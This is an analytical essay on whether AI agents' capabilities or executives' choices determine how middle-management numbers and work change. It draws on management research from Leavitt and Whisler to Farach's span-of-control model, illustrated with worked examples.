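# Technology or Managerial Choice: What Decides How AI Agents Change Middle Management, and What Follows for Oversight

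## Middle managers, AI agents and the question in dispute

Middle managers turn the policies of those above them into work for those below, and report back up on how it is going. Researchers have argued about how computers affect these jobs since 1958, when Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler forecast that computers would reduce the number of middle managers. Others replied that the outcome depends mostly on the people who buy the computers and decide how to use them. AI agents, which can work through a long task on a computer with little supervision, have revived the argument. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) reports that around 41% of employees in a worldwide survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry said their companies had trimmed management layers in 2025. Whether agents caused the trimming is a separate question, and the answer also affects who will be around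 to check the agents, since companies increasingly expect the remaining managers to do it.

### Who counts as a middle manager

Studies that draw the boundaries of middle management in different places count different people. The information-systems researchers Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, set the lower boundary just above first-line supervisors, who oversee the work directly, and the upper one just below department heads, who design policies and procedures. The gas distributor they studied, which they called Energy Inc., had seven levels: president, vice-presidents, department heads, division heads, section heads, first-line supervisors and operating staff. Its middle managers were the division heads and section heads. Of the seven earlier studies in their review that pointed to a decline in middle management, only one defined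 the term. The lack of a definition weakens the other six, because a shift supervisor and a manager one step below the executives have little in common, and a count that pools them can miss a fall in one group and a rise in the other.

The usual starting point for describing what managers do is the work of Henry Mintzberg, a Canadian management scholar who observed five chief executives for a week each. *The Manager's Job* (Mintzberg, 1975) combines those observations with other researchers' studies of foremen, sales managers and hospital administrators, and sorts managers' work into ten roles in three groups. The interpersonal roles come with the position: representing the unit on ceremonial occasions, leading its staff, and keeping up contacts outside the chain of command. The informational roles are gathering news, passing it to the staff and speaking for the unit to outsiders. The decisional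 roles are starting improvements, handling disturbances, allocating resources and negotiating.

Managers do most of this by talking. The five chief executives spent 78% of their time in oral communication, and managers in two British studies spent 66% and 80%, so much of what a manager knows is never written down. The roles also depend on one another, so a manager who loses outside contacts soon has less information to share with staff and to base decisions on. Mintzberg concluded that nobody can remove one role and leave the job intact, which complicates any plan to hand the informational part to a machine.

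### One day at BT

*29 Days of Managing* (Mintzberg, 2009) describes 15 March 1996, when Mintzberg followed Alan Whelan, a sales manager at the British telecommunications company BT. Whelan spent the morning with his management team on an end-of-year review of sales figures, budgets, forecasts and plans. He spent much of the rest of the day trying to get one signature for a bid to build an anti-fraud system for welfare payments. BT was a subcontractor in the bid, and Whelan estimated its share at about £100 million, but the group finance director was reluctant to approve it. Whelan went looking for his boss and left voicemails. He, his boss and a colleague eventually decided that they owed the client a warning before the weekend.

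In between, he read and signed a new employee's contract, apologised to someone whose promotion had dragged on, discussed pay rises and briefed the colleague who would stand in for him for two weeks. He estimated that he spent 80% of his time on matters inside BT. He reached the client that evening, gave him the bad news and persuaded him to wait, and the signature came on Monday.

### What an AI agent could do of that day

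An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with limited human direction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 of the most prominent ones, 13 of them for business workflows. To be included, an agent had to do most of a task without continuous input from the user, and to break a broad goal into steps and use tools at least three times on its own. It also had to be able to change things on a computer as well as chat, and to cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. The index uses a five-point scale for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

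AI agents' scores on office work depend on who grades them. In *APEX Benchmarks*, which the company Mercor builds with professionals, the best agent scored 75.5% on tasks that take several hours in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, and the two best averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The agents of late 2026 therefore do a large part of such work, but someone still needs to check it.

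Nobody has tested an agent on a day of Whelan's work, but we can make a fair guess at what it could do. Goldman lists gathering information, communicating updates, scheduling meetings and tracking progress among the tasks agents can now do. An agent could therefore prepare for the morning's review, send the repeated requests for news of the signature, and write a handover note for the stand-in, as far as the facts are in the files. It could not provide what Whelan had picked up in conversation and never written down.

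The new employee's contract is different because the limit is agent scope, meaning the tasks, permissions and number of unsupervised steps that an organisation allows an agent. An agent can read the contract and flag an odd clause, and with the right software access it could probably sign it too. But a signature commits BT, and BT decides who may commit it. The same limit applies to pay rises. An agent could also draft the apology for the late promotion in seconds, but it would mean very little, because the point of such an apology is that it comes from the boss.

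Other managers would divide their days differently. In *What Do Managers Do?*, the economists Benson and Shaw (2025) distinguish managers of people from managers of projects. Where staff work independently and their results are easy to measure, or they care a lot about the work, managers mostly hire, train and retain people. Where a team produces one thing together, managers monitor, plan and coordinate. If agents are best at keeping track of things, they should take over more of the work of managing projects than of managing people, though most managers do some of both.

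### Spans and layers

A manager's span of control is the number of people or agents the manager directly supervises. A management layer is one level of authority in the hierarchy, and flattening is a reduction in the number of layers. The number of layers a company needs depends on its managers' spans and the size of its front-line staff. An invented company with 256 front-line staff illustrates this, first with every manager supervising four people and then with every manager supervising eight.

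| Level | Span of four | Span of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Director | 1 | 1 |
| Division heads | 4 | 0 |
| Section heads | 16 | 4 |
| First-line supervisors | 64 | 32 |
| Front-line staff | 256 | 256 |

(In the second column the director has only four direct reports.) The company goes from four management layers to three and from 85 managers to 37. As a rule of thumb, a company with N front-line staff and a span of s needs about N/(s − 1) managers. The number of supervisors halves, but the number of middle managers drops from 20 to 4, because the effect of a wider span compounds at each level up. So a tool that lets each manager handle more people could eliminate most middle-management jobs without doing all the work of any middle manager.

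Real companies are less regular, and they can lose middle managers without losing a layer. At Energy Inc., the number of middle managers fell from 173 to 155 between 1988 and 1991, while total staff grew from 1,318 to 1,397. The number of employees per middle manager therefore rose from 7.6 to 9.0.

### Fewer managers, or different work

Those figures don't show what the remaining 155 managers did. The number of middle managers and the content of their work are separate outcomes, but people who argue about AI and management often conflate them. Mintzberg argued in *Managing* (2009) that the content hardly changes. In his view, managers face new issues each decade but deal with them in much the same way, mostly by word of mouth, though he allowed that e-mail might be making a difference. One can accept that and still expect the number of managers to collapse. BT had cut its workforce from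 225,000 to 125,000 in the years around Whelan's day, and his job was still recognisably a manager's job.

The number of managers can also hold steady while their work is transformed. Surveys rarely separate changes in headcount from changes in the work. *Managers face heavier workloads as AI adds pressure* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey of 521 business and human-resources leaders in the United States and Britain by Betterworks, which sells performance-management software. More than 80% said the manager's role had grown over three years, and 47% said managers now led larger teams. But a larger team makes a manager's job bigger with or without AI agents, so the survey doesn't establish the cause.

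### Three views of what decides the outcome

On the determinist view, a technology's capabilities and costs determine how managerial work changes, and competition forces firms to make those changes. A firm that keeps paying managers for work a machine does more cheaply will eventually copy its rivals or lose to them.

On the choice view, the outcome depends on who controls the technology and which interests they pursue with it. Top managers with that control tend to use the technology to cut positions below them, while middle managers with that control tend to use it to enlarge their own departments.

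On the interaction view, technology and its users change each other over time, so no outcome is final. A new system makes some arrangements possible, managers choose among them and adapt the system to fit their choice, and the adapted system changes what they can do next.

Pinsonneault and Kraemer call these the technological, managerial and structurational perspectives. The first is easy to find in current writing about AI. Lee (2026), in *AI agents need middle managers too*, argues that once it costs almost nothing to move and reconcile information inside a company, the roles built for that purpose must change, which is determinist because it treats the change as unavoidable.

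The first two views are closer than they look, because they disagree mostly about how much choice executives really have. Benson and Shaw assume that technology determines what workers and managers do, but add that firms choose the technology to maximise profit, while mid-level managers take it as given. If competition leaves a firm only one profitable option, its executives have no real choice and the determinist is right, but if several options would keep the firm in business, the choice among them depends on someone's interests.

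### Four tests

Anyone can make any of the three views fit events after they happen. One view predicts better than another if someone who held it would have won a bet, made beforehand, against someone who held the other. Four kinds of bet are worth making.

| Test | Determinist view | Choice view | Interaction view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction: do the numbers fall or rise? | They fall wherever the work is mostly routine and informational, whoever is in control | They fall where top managers control the systems and rise where middle managers do | They depend on both the work and the control, and can reverse |
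| Variation: how far do firms with the same technology differ? | Little, and less each year as competition removes the laggards | Widely, for as long as control and interests differ | Widely, and firms that began alike drift apart |
| Timing: when does the change come? | Once the technology is good and cheap enough, plus time to learn it | After a shift in who is in control or what they want, however old the technology | In rounds of use, redesign and further use |
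| Mechanism: how does it happen? | The system takes over the tasks of the jobs that go | Someone with authority picks the jobs, including some the system cannot do | Managers alter the system, and the altered system changes their jobs |

The direction of change is the weakest of the four. Pinsonneault and Kraemer point out that the technological perspective also implies growth in middle management where the work consists mainly of unstructured decisions, because the machine takes over only a small part of that work and frees time for the rest. We therefore learn little from a fall or rise in middle management unless we know what the managers were doing before.

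The best way to test the determinist view against the choice view is to see how much outcomes vary among similar firms, and AI agents offer an unusually good chance to do this. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so thousands of firms are in effect buying the same capabilities. If similar firms end up with very different hierarchies, and the differences last, determinists will have to explain why.

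Most of the computer applications that later helped executives at Energy Inc. cut middle managers were already running before 1986, when the government deregulated the gas industry. The executives did not make the cuts until competitors arrived and profits fell. This counts against the idea that technological capability alone determines whether firms cut managers, but a determinist can fairly reply that, in the theory, competition forces firms to use the technology, and Energy Inc. had only just begun to face competition.

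The mechanism was also mixed. A new information system gave the head of operations direct access to data that the middle managers of the appliances section had handled, and two years later the company laid those managers off. This sequence suggests that the system replaced them. However, the vice-presidents told Pinsonneault and Kraemer that they had invested in computers to prepare for competition, and managers saw wider spans of control for department heads as the main way to prepare. The evidence comes from fifteen interviews at one company and partly supports each view.

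Supporters of each view can also explain away a failed prediction. A determinist can ask for more time. Pinsonneault and Kraemer cite a study of American industries between 1975 and 1985 in which the effects of computer investment took up to five years to show in full, and 24 of the 30 agents in the index came out, or gained their main agent features, in 2024 or 2025. On that schedule, a determinist need not concede anything before about 2030. A supporter of the choice view can say that the decision-makers must have wanted the result, but this explains nothing unless someone established beforehand what they wanted. The interaction view is the hardest to disprove because it allows for nearly any outcome. Its supporters earn credit only when they find reversals, or users remaking a system, that the other two camps would have considered unlikely.

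## The case that the technology decides

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler set out the determinist case in a 1958 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Management in the 1980s*. The technology they had in mind had no agreed name, so they called it information technology, a term still in use. It covered fast computers, mathematical methods for making decisions (finding the cheapest production schedule, for example) and programs that would imitate higher forms of thinking, though such programs barely existed yet.

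Kimble and McLoughlin, in *Computer based Information Systems and Managers' Work*, summarize the article as three forecasts. Top managers would do an even larger share of the innovating, planning and creative work. The number of middle managers would fall sharply, and most of those who remained would be routine technicians. Top managers would control middle managers just as Taylorism had let middle managers control workers. Taylorism, begun by the engineer Frederick Taylor, is the practice of studying manual work, writing down the best way to do it and requiring workers to follow the instructions.

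Taylor's engineers had moved the planning of work from the shop floor to an office. Leavitt and Whisler expected the same thing to happen one level up. Once a formula can determine how much stock to order, the company no longer needs a manager to decide, and the planning passes to whoever writes the formulas. Technology Decisions' *Management in the 2040s* quotes the forecast that planning would go to specialists who hardly existed in 1958.

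They argued separately for centralisation. Top managers in the 1950s had delegated decisions largely because they couldn't keep up with the size and complexity of their companies, and a machine that let them keep up would also let them take the decisions back. This argument assumes that top managers want the decisions back, so even the founding text of the determinist view doesn't rely on technology alone.

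The argument behind the second forecast is still the core of the determinist case, regardless of how the forecasts turned out. The argument is that middle managers mostly pass on information and make structured decisions, machines can do both more cheaply, and firms that keep paying people to do this work are at a competitive disadvantage.

### What middle managers spend their time on

The management writer Peter Drucker stated the first premise bluntly in *The Coming of the New Organization* (1988), arguing that whole layers of management neither make decisions nor lead, but serve mainly as "relays" that boost faint signals passing through the company. He wrote that one of America's largest defence contractors discovered this when it asked what information its top managers needed and where it came from. Cheek (2026), in *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks with AI*,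 likewise writes that companies created middle management to route information because they had no networks.

A single contractor is weak evidence for a claim about whole layers of management, and it is hard to reconcile with Mintzberg's conclusion that nobody can separate a manager's informational roles from the rest of the job.

A determinist can accept Mintzberg's point. The argument holds as long as relaying messages and making routine decisions take up a good part of a manager's week, even if every manager does other work too. If a machine takes over that part, each remaining manager supervises more people, and that alone can eliminate most middle-management jobs.

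The premise is also stronger now than it was in 1958 or 1988. A structured decision is one for which someone can write down in advance what information matters and how to choose, such as whether an expense claim is within the rules. Early computers could make such a decision only if a clerk had first turned everything relevant into numbers or codes. An AI agent can read the e-mails, the contract and the meeting transcript, so many decisions that were once too messy to structure can now be structured. An agent still can't learn what managers hear in unrecorded conversations, but it will miss less in a company that records more of them.

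### When a machine is cheaper

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a company that gives each task to whichever person or agent has the lowest cost after adjusting for risk. An agent may therefore be able to do a task and still not be the cheaper choice. A person's cost includes pay, skill and the risk of errors, absence and resignation. An agent's cost includes the running cost, the cost of the capability the task needs and a share of the fixed cost of developing the system. That share shrinks the more often the company uses the system. The agent's cost also includes the risks that it will be unreliable, break rules or embarrass the company.

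Suppose, using invented figures, that a manager's weekly progress report costs a company $40, counting the manager's time and expected mistakes. An agent costs $100,000 to set up, then $5 per report to run and $15 per report in expected mistakes. Over 1,000 reports, the agent costs $120 per report, so the company should leave the job to its managers. Over 10,000 reports, it costs $30 per report, so the company should switch. The costs are equal at 5,000 reports. But if the agent's expected mistakes cost $35 or more per report, it is more expensive than the manager at any volume.

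In this model, jobs can change suddenly even when costs fall gradually. If the person costs $40 and the agent's cost falls from $41 to $39, the whole task moves to the agent at once, unless a rule reserves some of it for people. Companies would still use both people and agents, because the risks differ from task to task. If agents keep getting cheaper or safer while people's costs stay the same, and switching between them costs almost nothing, a task that has moved never has to move back. A determinist can therefore explain a long period of little change followed by a rush of job cuts without assuming that what anyone wanted had changed.

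Banerjee and colleagues are more cautious about hierarchies. In their model, agents reduce the number of layers only if, whenever a hierarchy is deeper than would be best with people alone, removing a layer does not raise the company's lowest achievable cost. For middle managers to be the most exposed group, a further condition must hold. Replacing someone may save more but become less feasible with each step up the hierarchy, and the combined effect must peak in the middle. The model also assumes, without measuring it, that extra capability costs no more in an agent than extra skill costs in a front-line worker. If all this holds, the results show only what would be cheapest for a company. To argue that companies will do what is cheapest, the determinist relies on competition.

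### What competition does

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a careful account of this step in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He complained that scholars mostly used "technological determinism" to dismiss claims they disliked, and proposed using it for claims that give more weight than usual to technology's own momentum and its power to shape society.

Technological determinism can be strong or weak. Strong determinism, which hardly anyone defends, is the view that technology develops by its own logic and fixes how people live and work, whatever they want. Weak determinism is the view that technology changes the cost of each arrangement, which makes some arrangements much more likely to last than others. On this view, people still choose, but over time their choices matter less than the costs.

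In Dafoe's account, military and economic competition links costs to outcomes. Nobody has to plan the result or even understand it. Companies can organise themselves for any reason, including habit or the chief executive's vanity. Those whose arrangements work better grow, and the others imitate them, shrink or get bought, until the surviving companies look as if somebody had designed them for the technology. Dafoe treats this as a special case of a more general process of selection, which can also be driven by social preferences. The determinist conclusion therefore holds only where competition is strong and the arrangement makes a real difference to who wins.

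Dafoe argued that technological determinists and their opponents can both be right because they study different scales. A researcher who studies one company for a year mostly sees executives arguing about whom to keep, but across an industry over twenty years, the results of those arguments average out and the effect of costs becomes visible.

Other things being equal, a determinist should expect companies with thin margins to cut managers sooner, as a rough calculation suggests. Suppose managers account for 10% of a company's costs and it can do without half of them. If the company keeps 4% of its revenue as profit, the saving more than doubles its profit, and a rival that doesn't make the same cut will soon come under pressure. If it keeps 30%, the same cut raises profit by only about 12%, which a similarly profitable rival can ignore for years. Energy Inc. fits this prediction reasonably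 well, since it had little reason to economise on managers before deregulation.

But competition gives an advantage to companies that choose the option that is cheaper after all its consequences are counted, whether that is machines or managers. If a company sheds its middle managers and then finds that nobody knows why a key customer left, it may lose to a rival that kept them. The competition premise therefore supports the determinist's argument only if the cost premise is also true.

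Cheek, a senior lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management, combines the two with few reservations. He argues that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that keep a person in the loop for decisions a machine could have made a day earlier. He says that delaying decisions about prices, supply routes or customer queries to hold a meeting or reach a consensus creates a bottleneck that could threaten the company's existence. He compares this with automatic emergency braking, where people die if the system waits for the driver. The comparison is weak because a braking system has one goal and a fraction of a second to act, whereas most pricing decisions can wait an hour, and people may disagree about what the price is supposed to achieve.

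He concedes that companies face a "reliability tax" at first. Checking a new agent's output takes longer than doing the work would have, and work gets slower and riskier before it gets faster. He argues that the winners persist until they trust the agent to act alone. He would keep people for decisions where delegating to AI could do harm even with safeguards, and give everything else to the machines. How much work people keep then depends on how many such decisions there are, a question the economic theory of hierarchies helps answer.

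### Why hierarchies have managers at all

The economist Luis Garicano proposed in 2000 that the time communication takes determines how many people a manager can supervise, and he and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg extended the theory in 2006. In a knowledge hierarchy, workers solve common problems themselves and pass the rest to a manager who can solve rarer ones. Problems the manager can't solve go up another level. The company doesn't have to teach everyone everything, but managers have to spend time listening and explaining.

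A manager's span of control then depends on how many questions each worker asks and how long each one takes. If each worker asks one question a day and each question takes 48 minutes of the manager's eight-hour day, the manager can serve ten workers. The manager can serve twenty if better communication halves the time per question, or if workers find the answers to half their questions without asking.

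These two routes to a wider span affect who decides in different ways. Easier communication makes more problems worth sending upward, so the people at the top matter more. When knowledge is easier to acquire, workers can settle more problems themselves. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) cites work by Bloom and colleagues in which information technology decentralised firms and communication technology centralised them. An AI agent could have either effect, because it can pass a worker's question upward or answer it. The theory therefore supports Leavitt and Whisler's forecast of fewer middle managers better than their forecast that decisions would move to the top. Even the wider span isn't automatic, since in a related model by Xu and colleagues spans narrow before they widen.

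### Farach's model

In older versions of the theory, cheaper communication widens spans without limit. Alex Farach, who works at Microsoft, asks what happens if some part of a manager's work can't be made cheaper. In his model each subordinate takes up a fraction *c* of the manager's time, and that fraction depends on how much AI the company has:

c(K) = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + gK)

Here *K* is the company's stock of AI that helps with coordination, and *g* is how effective it is. Without AI, each subordinate costs the manager c₀. Part of that is routine, such as chasing updates and passing on instructions, and it shrinks as *K* grows. The remainder, *f*, is the floor: the time a person must still spend on consequential decisions about each subordinate's work. The other two quantities follow from *c*:

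span = 1 / c(K)

layers = log N / log(span), rounded up

where *N* is the number of front-line staff.

Suppose a company has 5,000 front-line staff and each subordinate takes up an eighth of a manager's time (c₀ = 0.125), or five hours of a 40-hour week. Each manager can supervise eight people, a span of 8, and the company needs five management layers. Suppose also that one hour and 36 minutes of those five hours goes on decisions that only a person can make (f = 0.04). If AI cuts the remaining three hours and 24 minutes to a quarter (gK = 3), or 51 minutes, each subordinate takes two hours and 27 minutes. Each manager can then supervise about 16 people, and the company needs four layers.

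After this, more AI helps less and less because the routine part is already small. Even if it vanished, the manager would still need to spend an hour and 36 minutes on each subordinate, so 40 hours would be enough for only 25 subordinates. Without that minimum, the span would keep growing.

| gK | Span and layers with f = 0.04 | Span and layers with f = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, five layers | 8, five layers |
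| 3 | about 16, four layers | 32, three layers |
| 9 | about 21, three layers | 80, two layers |
| 99 | about 24, three layers | 800, two layers |
| Growing without end | approaches 25, three layers | no limit, eventually one layer |

These numbers only illustrate how the formulas work. Nobody has measured *f*, and Farach says he imposed the floors in his model rather than estimating them from firms.

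Even so, the need for human judgment may not protect most management jobs in this example. The rule of thumb that a company needs about N/(s − 1) managers gives roughly 714 at the start, about 326 once the span reaches 16, and about 208 at the limit of 25. So seven in ten management jobs can go even if every manager spends almost a third of the week on decisions no machine may take. If each subordinate needs a minimum amount of a manager's work, the company needs a minimum number of managers, but that number can be far below the current one.

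The number of layers also falls in steps. This company drops to four layers when the span passes 8.4 and to three when it passes 17.1. Between those points the span can double without changing the number of layers, even though the company needs fewer managers as the span grows. A researcher who counts only layers could easily conclude that the technology was having no effect.

In Farach's model, if more skilled managers gain more from AI, they can take on bigger teams sooner, and their pay rises above other managers' pay. The others eventually catch up if all managers face the same floor, but some of the gap is permanent if their floors differ. These results assume a fixed set of managers and a fixed rule for sharing each team's output, so we can infer little from them about a company that is firing people. But they offer a reason why middle managers might split into winners and losers, as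 Leavitt and Whisler expected.

The floor limits the span only on the assumption that each additional subordinate brings additional decisions. A fixed duty, such as a monthly board report that takes a day however large the team is, uses up some of a manager's time but doesn't stop the rest from being spread over more and more people. It also isn't obvious that the formula carries over from people to agents. Farach notes that someone who supervises several agents may face monitoring costs for each of them, but that treating those costs as the same *c* would need a separate test.

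### Who sets the floor

If *f* is zero, the determinist is entirely right, and if it is large, the limits of the technology matter more than its power. But *f* may not be a fact about technology at all. Farach allows that the floor may come from missing information, from the need for judgment or from accountability, and his model doesn't distinguish between them. If a law requires a named person to approve every dismissal, or a company lets only directors sign contracts above £1 million, then lawmakers or managers have set part of *f*, and they, rather than the technology, determine how flat the company can get.

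The determinists' oldest reply is about judgment. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, wrote that computers were about to reach "the very core of managerial activity", meaning judgment and intuition. Myers, in *The Impact of Computers on Management*, reprints the passage beside Leavitt and Whisler's article as an example of predictions that assumed the rapid progress of the 1950s would continue into the 1980s. The predictions were far too early, but that doesn't show they were wrong about the direction.

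Machines can reduce the need for good judgment without having it themselves. Farach puts a decision in the floor only if it has serious consequences and nobody can try out the alternatives first without spending much time or money. A newspaper editor deciding whether to run a contested story is in this position, because nobody can take the story back once it is published. But a manager choosing between five designs for a sales campaign needs judgment only while trying all five takes too much time or money. If agents can build and test all five within days at little expense, the manager can pick the one that sold most instead of having to judge beforehand which one will.

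The AI systems of 2026 still often get the harder decisions wrong. Farach cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues that tests models at points where work can go in materially different directions. On average, the models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the earlier work had already turned up the deciding evidence, but only 21.0% of the time when finding it would take substantial further work. In a comparison of two models, letting them reason for longer changed little overall. Farach points out that the benchmark doesn't measure *f*. The results suggest, however, that a floor based on missing information won't vanish merely because models reason for longer, although cheaper trials would supply some of that information.

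For floors that managers choose, the determinist can appeal to competition, arguing that managers can set *f* wherever they like but can't control what it costs them. Suppose the company in the example keeps *f* at 0.04 because its executives like to be consulted, while a rival manages with 0.02. At the limit, the rival's managers can each supervise 50 people, so it needs about 100 managers instead of 208. If the rival's decisions are about as good, the first company is paying over a hundred extra salaries because of its executives' preference. It can do that for a while, and for a long time in an industry with high margins.

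Laws are a harder problem for determinists. A law that applies to every company in a market raises everyone's costs together, so no company there loses ground to competitors by obeying it. Determinists can answer that countries also compete, and that a country with expensive rules will lose business and relax them. That may be true in the long run, but the process is slow and uncertain, because countries keep costly laws for many reasons and can make foreign sellers follow them too.

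A better reply is that a law can easily settle who must approve a decision, but not so easily how long that person thinks about it. Where required approval costs money, competition will push companies to spend as little time on it as they can. Unless somebody checks, a manager who approves forty dismissals in an afternoon satisfies the rule as well as one who reads every file. The law would still set a floor, but the real *f*, the time people actually spend, would fall towards zero. I think this is the strongest part of the determinist case, because it doesn't assume much about future machines.

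Determinists risk using *f* to explain any result. If spans stop widening, they can say that spans have hit the floor, and if spans widen again, that the floor has dropped. Farach's remedy is to classify decisions by how irreversible, costly or slow they are before looking at anyone's span of control. This would make the determinist view testable. If companies in a competitive industry, with no legal barrier to using agents, kept people making decisions for ten years that agents could make as well and more cheaply, the choice view would have the better explanation.

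### A determinist who stops short

Few people who accept the premises follow them to their conclusion. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI and chair of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, is an example. In August 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), he told reporters that AI would have the upper hand in every field that involves data. His October argument about roles built to move information closely resembles Leavitt and Whisler's.

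But Lee's headline was "AI agents need middle managers too", and he expects human value to lie increasingly in intuition, emotional connection and dealings between people. In Farach's model, this means he expects the routine part of *c* to collapse and *f* to stay above zero. He is therefore a determinist about the old job of middle management, but less of one about whether middle managers will exist.

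Lee departs more sharply from this view in *Why Almost Every Corporate AI Transformation Fails* (Lee, 2026). He argues that companies are using the most capable technology ever built on the least important problems. If so, the results are poor because of where executives choose to use the technology. A determinist will answer that competitors who choose better will take these companies' customers, so such failures should become rarer.

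## The case that managers decide

Lee's complaint that companies use powerful technology on unimportant problems is a criticism of executives rather than machines. Supporters of the choice view also focus on executives' decisions. They accept that computers change costs, but argue that powerful people in a company can usually still choose among several arrangements.

### Strategic choice

By the early 1970s researchers had measured many organisations and found that structure varied with circumstances; larger organisations, for instance, had more levels. In *Organizational Structure, Environment and Performance*, the management scholar John Child (1972) objected that models in which circumstances produce structure explained organisations only "at one remove", because they ignored the political process in which power-holders decide what to do. A correlation between size and number of levels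 doesn't show who added the levels or what they hoped to gain.

Child called these decisions strategic choice. Power-holders choose the structure, but they also try to change the environment that supposedly constrains them, for example by buying a competitor or lobbying for a rule. They also decide which standards of performance matter. A bank may find that it has too many managers if it judges its branches on cost per customer, but too few if it judges them on fraud losses, so someone has to choose the measure before anyone can work out the best structure.

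The determinist's cost comparison has the same gap. In the invented example of the weekly progress report, the result depended on the cost of the agent's expected mistakes. Some of that cost would be embarrassment or lost goodwill, which have no market price, so whoever estimates it has considerable influence over whether the manager keeps the task.

### Interests in the design of a machine

Child wrote about organisations, and supporters of the social shaping of technology make a similar argument about technology. They say that values and interests influence how people design a machine and how they later decide to use it.

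The historian David Noble made this argument about machine tools, which cut metal parts, in *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979). A machinist traditionally guided the tool with cranks and levers and judged the cut by feel, sound and sight. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate this work. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it could then repeat. In numerical control, a programmer in an office turned a drawing of the part into instructions for the machine, and the machinist mostly watched.

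Numerical control won out after the US Air Force paid for much of its development. Managers hoped it would free them from relying on skilled machinists, who were the core of strong unions. Noble concluded that the winning design owed a lot to these interests. But numerical control also had a technical advantage, because the Air Force wanted intricate aircraft parts that were very hard to cut by hand. The case therefore doesn't prove that interests alone decided the outcome.

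The political theorist Langdon Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, warned against taking social shaping too literally. He thought technical details matter, which they wouldn't if social and economic forces explained everything about a technology. Noble's own example depends on such details, since record-playback needed a machinist's skill for every new part and numerical control didn't. *Perspectives on Technology and Work Organization*, a review by Haddad, Liker and Karlin (1999), argues for a more defensible version of the claim, that a technology's effect on work depends on many things, including the company's reasons for introducing it, its management philosophy and its agreement with its workers.

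### What managers want from computers

The choice view needs a mechanism linking these interests to the number of middle managers. Pinsonneault and Kraemer describe one mechanism for top managers and another for middle managers, with opposite effects on that number.

Top managers depend on middle managers for information about operations. Middle managers can withhold, slant or change that information, so top managers can never be quite sure it is accurate. A computer system that takes data directly from operations lets top managers bypass the people in between. They then have reason to remove middle managers, both to save on salaries and to gain control.

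A determinist would also predict the first reason, so only the second distinguishes the choice view. The cases that help decide between the two views are those in which top managers cut positions that the system can't replace cheaply, or keep expensive managers who tell them what they want to know.

Middle managers' prestige, power and pay depend mainly on the size of the units they run. A new system gives them grounds to ask for technical staff and equipment. It also gives them information and expertise that other departments need, and sometimes a way around the company's controls. They can use these advantages to take on more decisions, and then ask for more people to help make them.

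Pinsonneault and Kraemer illustrate the argument with a study by Blau and colleagues of 110 New Jersey manufacturers. Companies with computers in their plants tended to make more decisions at plant level, while those with computers at head office tended to be more centralised. However, a computer's location is only a rough guide to who controls it, and a company that already trusted its plant managers might have been more willing to give them one.

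Both mechanisms could carry over to AI agents. An agent that reads every project file could give a vice-president a progress report that no middle manager has edited. But if middle managers and their staff write the files, they can still shape the report, and they may write more carefully once they know who is reading. Middle managers' incentives to adopt agents depend largely on whether their company counts agents when it judges the size of a unit. A manager who gains status from a large budget has reason to ask for many agents, but one who gains it from a large staff has reason to conclude that the agents aren't ready. Researchers have begun to test experimentally whether managers act as gatekeepers in this way.

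### How a company justifies a machine

In *The Politics of Technological Change*, the sociologist Robert J. Thomas complained that theorists on both sides assumed a great deal about how rationally managers solve problems, because few of them had studied how organisations select new technology (Thomas, 1988). He then examined such decisions at four American manufacturers for *What Machines Can't Do*, which draws on nearly 300 interviews (Thomas, 1994).

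One case concerns an aircraft company's flexible machining system, a group of computer-controlled machine tools that can switch between parts with little manual resetting. Thomas divides the case into choosing between technologies, choosing among options within the selected technology, and implementing it. Studies of a technology's "impact" usually start at implementation, after people have already made many of the decisions.

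Before the company would buy the system, its supporters had to show a return on investment (ROI). Thomas calls this stage "finessing the ROI" and the next one "pitching the technology". In his account, the financial case was a requirement the supporters had to get past, and the numbers alone didn't determine the decision.

A system's supporters can get it past a financial test without lying. In an invented example, a company requires every machine to pay for itself within three years. A $6 million system that saves $1.5 million a year in wages would take four years to pay for itself, so it fails. If its supporters add $600,000 a year for less scrap and faster delivery, it pays for itself in under three years and passes. The extra savings may be real, but nobody can check them in advance, and someone who disliked the system would have left them out.

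Other studies suggest that the aircraft company wasn't unusual. *Organizational politics, strategic change and the evaluation of CAD* (1996) describes how British manufacturers first bought computer-aided design software. Junior engineers proposed it and had to justify it with a conventional cost-benefit analysis, whatever their own reasons for wanting it. In *Adoption Complexity and Economies of Scope for New Process Technology in Manufacturing*, Ettlie and Penner-Hahn studied 39 American plants and found that some justified new equipment with a single goal and others with a long list. Plants that bought flexible systems didn't automatically become more flexible.

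A determinist can answer that markets eventually expose a bad investment, however well someone pitched it. Markets do expose disastrous investments, but they are less likely to expose a system that works tolerably well, because the company never finds out how the alternative would have done.

### Decisions presented as inevitable

Executives have to explain their decisions to people who may lose by them, and they can cite technology to present the outcome as something nobody chose. In *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers*, Leonardi and Jackson (2004) studied how executives did this in two mergers. In June 2000 Qwest, a young internet-network company with no local telephone customers, took over US West, a telephone company with 25 million. In January 2001 the internet provider AOL took over the media group Time Warner. Leonardi and Jackson collected nearly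 250 newspaper articles from 1998 to 2002, along with speeches and press releases, and arranged them by date to see what story the companies told.

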